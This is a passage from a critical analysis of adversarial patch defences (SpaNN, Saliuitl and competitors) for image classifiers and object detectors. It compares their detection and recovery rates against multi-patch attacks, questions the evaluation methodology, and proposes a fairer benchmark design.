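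Each row leaves out the attacks that failed, so the accuracies for one, two and four patches come from different sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10, one patch fooled the classifier on half the pictures and four patches on nearly four fifths. The four-patch row therefore includes many pictures on which a single patch failed. This could make a detector look better or worse as patches are added, even if it behaved the same on each picture.

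### Why some detectors got worse and others better

Themis can miss two strong patches because it hides them one at a time, and its search window may be too large for smaller patches. In *Saliuitl*, Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested whether Themis could restore the right label after successful ImageNet attacks. With a window made for the full 32×32 patch, it did so for 17.9% of attacks with two patches and 9.5% of attacks with four. With a window made for patches half that size, the figures were 17.4% and 8.6%. The smaller window did not help, so the main problem is probably that Themis hides only one area at a time.

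On the detector tests, Themis did slightly better with two patches than with one. Each shrunken copy may have been too weak to hide a person on its own, in which case covering either one would let the detector find the person again and set off the alarm. Covering a patch also hides less of the body when the patch takes up 10% of the person's box instead of 20%. Both explanations depend on the attack's design, so two patches optimised to work separately could reverse the result.

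Jedi's decline may come from its filter, which discards small scattered areas. NAPGuard uses the highest score among the patches it finds, so four patches give it four chances to detect the attack. The shrunken Princess patches have finer detail than the original, which may make them easier for NAPGuard and SpaNN to detect. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested none of these explanations.

Zheng and colleagues' separate tests with up to three patches also showed NAPGuard holding up fairly well.

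### Failed attacks and converted defences

*SpaNN* claims to beat other defences by up to 11 percentage points on object detection and 27 on image classification. These figures match its results for attacks that failed to fool the model. The 27-point lead comes from a single-patch test on ImageNet, where SpaNN scored 96.4% and NAPGuard 69.0%. On successful attacks, SpaNN's largest leads over the next best detector are about 8 points on object detection (Pascal VOC, two patches) and 16 points on image classification (CIFAR-10, two patches).

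Jedi and the converted version of Themis are poorly suited to detecting failed attacks because they raise an alarm only when hiding part of the image changes the model's output. Jedi therefore scored between 49% and 50% on failed ImageNet attacks, whatever the number of patches. These scores reflect the alarm rule and are a poor measure of how well Jedi finds patches.

Themis, Jedi and ObjectSeeker were converted in this way because their developers built them to restore the right output. The conversion seems to have hurt ObjectSeeker most. Its alarm score depends on the box from a masked picture that overlaps least with the original boxes, so a single stray box on a clean picture can cause a false alarm.

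In the *Saliuitl* tests, ObjectSeeker restored the output for 59.7% of successful two-patch attacks on INRIA and lost none of the clean predictions. An alarm that went off for exactly the recovered pictures would be about 80% accurate, but the converted version scored 59.8%. Part of this gap may come from tuning, since Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried many settings of ObjectSeeker's pruning and confidence thresholds for *Saliuitl*.

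### Other patches and fewer thresholds

Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN for classification on the same kind of image-specific attack they used to test it, so they ran another test with a ready-made patch meant to make a classifier label any picture as an electric guitar. For this test, they trained SpaNN on a different patch, originally made to attack the detector YOLOv3. SpaNN still detected most attacks with one, two and four guitar patches. It usually did better than NAPGuard, though the two were close with four patches on ImageNet.

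The guitar patch was a weak attack, though. It changed the label of 21.5% of ImageNet pictures with one patch, 33.5% with two and 29.2% with four. On CIFAR-10, it never changed the label of more than 17% of pictures. A detector that easily finds such patches could still miss more harmful ones.

SpaNN can also lose accuracy as the number of patches grows if it uses too few saliency thresholds. The table shows this for CIFAR-10, with successful and failed attacks combined, and includes the version of SpaNN trained without attacked pictures.

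| Thresholds | Training | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | With one-patch attacks | 98.2% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| 4 | Without attacks | 87.4% | 78.0% | 74.2% |
| 20 | With one-patch attacks | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 20 | Without attacks | 97.2% | 97.6% | 99.1% |

When SpaNN uses four thresholds and is trained without attacked pictures, its accuracy falls by 13 points between one patch and four. The same version shows no such fall on ImageNet. SpaNN's stability across patch numbers therefore depends on the settings and dataset, and an operator who reduces the number of thresholds to save time should test it again.

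Using more thresholds can lower accuracy. On INRIA, increasing the number from 20 to 50 lowered the standard version's accuracy with two patches from 98.8% to 97.1%. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect that the detection network starts to overfit its small training set.

### The adaptive attack used only one patch

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested SpaNN against an attacker who knows how it works. They again used INRIA, with one patch on an object, and optimised the patch p to minimise

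(1 − γ) × L(p) + γ × S(p),

where L(p) is low when the patch hides objects well and S(p) is SpaNN's average alarm score. The weight γ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. They tried seven values between 0 and 0.95 and made five patches for each.

As γ rose, SpaNN's detection rate fell, but the patches' success against the undefended detector fell faster. Byrd Victorica and colleagues conclude that SpaNN is robust to adaptive attacks. For one patch, the result supports this conclusion only if their optimiser could use S(p) effectively.

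That is doubtful because S(p) changes in jumps, as explained earlier, and the description of the attack gives the formula but no workaround. If S(p) gave the optimiser little guidance, raising γ would mainly have reduced the weight on hiding objects. The patches would then have become weaker without getting better at evading SpaNN.

The results for the other detectors are consistent with this. Jedi and Themis detected far fewer of the patches made with high values of γ, and NAPGuard's detection rate dropped sharply at γ = 0.95, even though the attacker had not optimised against any of these detectors. This may be because the patches looked less like patches.

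*Saliuitl* has a similar test, also with one patch on INRIA. In the printed formula, the attacker maximises the alarm score, which would make the patch easier to detect. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

Neither test shows what an adaptive attacker could do with two or four patches. More patches give the attacker more ways to shape the curves that SpaNN uses. For example, one patch could hide the object while another, with a very bright spot, raises the maximum of the feature map and moves every cut-off. It is unclear whether this would help the attacker, because the bright spot may itself trigger the alarm.

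### Running times

Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured running times on a computer with one NVIDIA T4 graphics card. SpaNN's time rises almost in proportion to the number of thresholds and stays the same for one, two and four patches. Pictures for the object detector take longer than those for the classifier because they are larger and have larger feature maps.

SpaNN is nearly as fast as Themis and NAPGuard when it uses ten thresholds or fewer. Byrd Victorica and colleagues recommend ten as a good balance between speed and accuracy, although their main accuracy results use 20. SpaNN is faster than ObjectSeeker even with a fairly large number of thresholds.

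The timing comparison with ObjectSeeker gives limited information about how the number of patches affects running time. The researchers timed the standard version, which runs the detector on the same 120 masked pictures however many patches there are. They did not time the version with a two-patch guarantee, which is the only one that needs more masks.

Clustering takes up nearly all of Saliuitl's detection time, and the small network that produces the alarm score needs only one or two milliseconds. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found no link between the number of patches and either detection time or recovery time. To get comparable recovery times for the classifier, they switched off the rule that stops recovery as soon as the label changes. In normal use the rule is on, so recovery could finish sooner and its time could depend on the attack.

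Byrd Victorica and colleagues kept the total patch area fixed when they timed attacks with two and four patches. For object detectors, they also timed Saliuitl with a full-size patch on every object, so the area grew with the number of patches, and again found no clear effect on running time. For classifiers, they timed only attacks with a fixed total area.

### How often Saliuitl restored the output

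Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested Saliuitl with the same attacks. Their recovery rate is the share of successful attacks where the defence restores the correct output. The lost prediction rate is the share of the matching clean pictures where the defence causes an error. A useful defence needs a high recovery rate, and it needs very few lost predictions because most pictures in ordinary use are clean.

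Each cell in the next two tables gives the recovery rate followed by the lost prediction rate. The FNS defence changes the classifier itself to limit unusually strong features.

| Pictures | Patches | Saliuitl | NutNet | PAD | FNS | Jedi | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 88.7 / 0.7% | 90.9 / 6.8% | 88.4 / 20.7% | 84.2 / 5.5% | 81.0 / 9.9% | 92.9 / 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 85.4 / 0.6% | 90.9 / 9.2% | 86.2 / 20.0% | 81.2 / 6.5% | 67.5 / 10.8% | 17.9 / 0.5% |
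| ImageNet | 4 | 84.4 / 0.9% | 90.4 / 9.0% | 82.2 / 19.6% | 78.9 / 8.2% | 60.3 / 9.2% | 9.5 / 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 97.4 / 0.1% | 96.4 / 0.3% | 96.2 / 1.8% | 83.2 / 4.4% | 81.1 / 1.3% | 86.5 / 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 97.9 / 0.1% | 96.2 / 0.3% | 91.4 / 1.4% | 84.1 / 2.9% | 63.2 / 2.5% | 45.5 / 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.5 / 0.0% | 95.0 / 0.2% | 82.4 / 2.7% | 82.6 / 3.0% | 25.4 / 2.2% | 25.2 / 0.5% |

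Saliuitl's recovery falls by about four points on ImageNet when the number of patches rises from one to four, and hardly changes on CIFAR-10. NutNet and FNS are also fairly stable. NutNet restores more ImageNet labels than Saliuitl, but it causes errors on about ten times as many clean pictures. A defence can therefore cope with several patches without SpaNN's curves. It helps to treat all suspicious areas together, as NutNet does, instead of one at a time, as Themis does.

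Object detectors give a different ranking. The table separates two patches on one object from one patch on every object.

| Pictures | Attack | Saliuitl | ObjectSeeker | PAD | Jedi | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | One patch | 59.1 / 1.5% | 65.2 / 0.0% | 31.8 / 30.3% | 30.3 / 45.5% | 22.7 / 0.0% |
| INRIA | Two on one object | 38.7 / 0.0% | 59.7 / 0.0% | 17.7 / 27.4% | 19.4 / 45.2% | 6.5 / 0.0% |
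| INRIA | One on every object | 47.5 / 0.0% | 41.9 / 0.0% | 22.4 / 25.1% | 17.3 / 36.3% | 9.5 / 0.6% |
| Pascal VOC | One patch | 54.0 / 2.9% | 64.8 / 0.6% | 29.4 / 25.7% | 24.2 / 45.5% | 15.9 / 1.4% |
| Pascal VOC | Two on one object | 53.8 / 1.3% | 60.3 / 2.0% | 24.3 / 28.0% | 20.1 / 50.0% | 5.3 / 0.9% |
| Pascal VOC | One on every object | 39.6 / 1.0% | 42.8 / 0.5% | 14.6 / 15.6% | 14.3 / 28.5% | 3.9 / 0.6% |

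On INRIA, Saliuitl recovered 39 of 66 pictures with one patch and 24 of 62 with two. On the much larger Pascal VOC set, its recovery rate barely changed, so the drop on INRIA may be partly due to the small sample.

ObjectSeeker lost only about five points when the object had two patches, even though two patches in opposite corners can remove its guarantee completely. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect that their patch positions left it enough of the image to detect the object. The shrunken copies may also have been too weak. If they hide an object only when both are visible, ObjectSeeker has to mask just one.

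One patch on every object reduced ObjectSeeker's recovery rate by more than 20 points on both datasets. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because a defence has to find every hidden object to restore the whole picture. The drop is also consistent with the earlier staircase example, in which any half of the picture that shows a given person also contains a patch on someone else.

ObjectSeeker also benefits from a measure that does not penalise extra boxes, because it keeps all the original boxes and adds new ones, so it rarely loses a clean prediction. *Saliuitl* therefore includes a second measure, the average precision on attacked pictures as a share of the undefended detector's average precision on clean ones. With two patches on INRIA, Saliuitl reached 60.0% on this measure and ObjectSeeker 50.4%. Which defence is better against two patches therefore depends on how much harm a false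 box causes.

### Settings chosen with the attack in view

For each row of these tables, Byrd Victorica and colleagues picked the setting of each defence that gave the largest difference between recovery and lost predictions. For Saliuitl, they tried 100 values of the alarm limit. They treated the other defences the same way, which makes the comparison fairer.

Each row of the results, for both SpaNN and its competitors, shows a detector at its best setting. This makes the comparison between patch numbers less realistic, because an operator has to choose one setting before knowing whether an attacker will use one patch or four. If the best alarm limit differs between the two, the published recovery rates are higher than the operator would get.

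The PatchCleanser results in *Saliuitl* call for more caution, because the one-patch and two-patch tests appear to have used different settings. With one patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser recovered 59.5% of the pictures but lost 57.2% of the clean predictions. With two patches, it recovered 9.9% and lost 9.5%. Each test counted only the pictures on which the attack succeeded, which were 89.6% of the test set with one patch and 94.3% of the same set with two. The two groups therefore overlap so heavily that a setting that lost 57.2% of the clean predictions in the first would lose at least 48% in the second.

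The two results must therefore come from very different settings, or at least one is wrong. They also conflict with earlier single-patch tests. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser barely lowered clean accuracy, and He and colleagues measured 86–91% accuracy under LaVAN's 3% patch. The drop from 59.5% to 9.9% fits the theory of how two patches defeat PatchCleanser, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

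### A test that would isolate the number of patches

The classifier tests already hold the total area fixed and optimise the patches anew for each number. They do not let the attacker choose the positions or adapt to the defence. The detector tests hold only the area fixed. A better test would change the number of patches and keep everything else as equal as possible:

1. Use the same pictures throughout, with one, two, four and 16 patches that cover 1,024 pixels in total. Their widths would be 32, about 23, 16 and 8 pixels.
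2. Optimise the content and positions of all the patches together, with the same number of steps and restarts for each number.
3. Repeat the optimisation against each defence, using smooth approximations or a gradient-free search where the defence changes in jumps.
4. Choose each defence's settings on separate pictures with at most one patch, then leave them unchanged.
5. Score every attacked picture, including those on which the attack fails, at a fixed false alarm rate such as 1%.

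With 2,000 attacked pictures for each number of patches, a change of three percentage points in a detection rate of about 90% would be clearly larger than sampling error. Measuring the false alarm rate would also require several thousand clean pictures.

An attack with 16 patches would also begin to resemble a distributed patch like DorPatch, whose pieces blend into the picture. Testing with and without a limit on the patches' visibility would show whether a detector fails because there are many patches or because they are faint.

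A real attacker can add stickers without shrinking the others, so a second series should keep each patch at 32×32 pixels. Comparing four of these patches with one 64×64 patch would separate the effect of the number of patches from the effect of their total area. For object detectors, both series should include tests with the patches on the same object and tests with them on different objects.

Researchers outside the SpaNN and Saliuitl team would be best placed to run this test. The same three people at KTH Royal Institute of Technology wrote both papers and used the same datasets, models and main attacks, so the two sets of results do not independently confirm each other.
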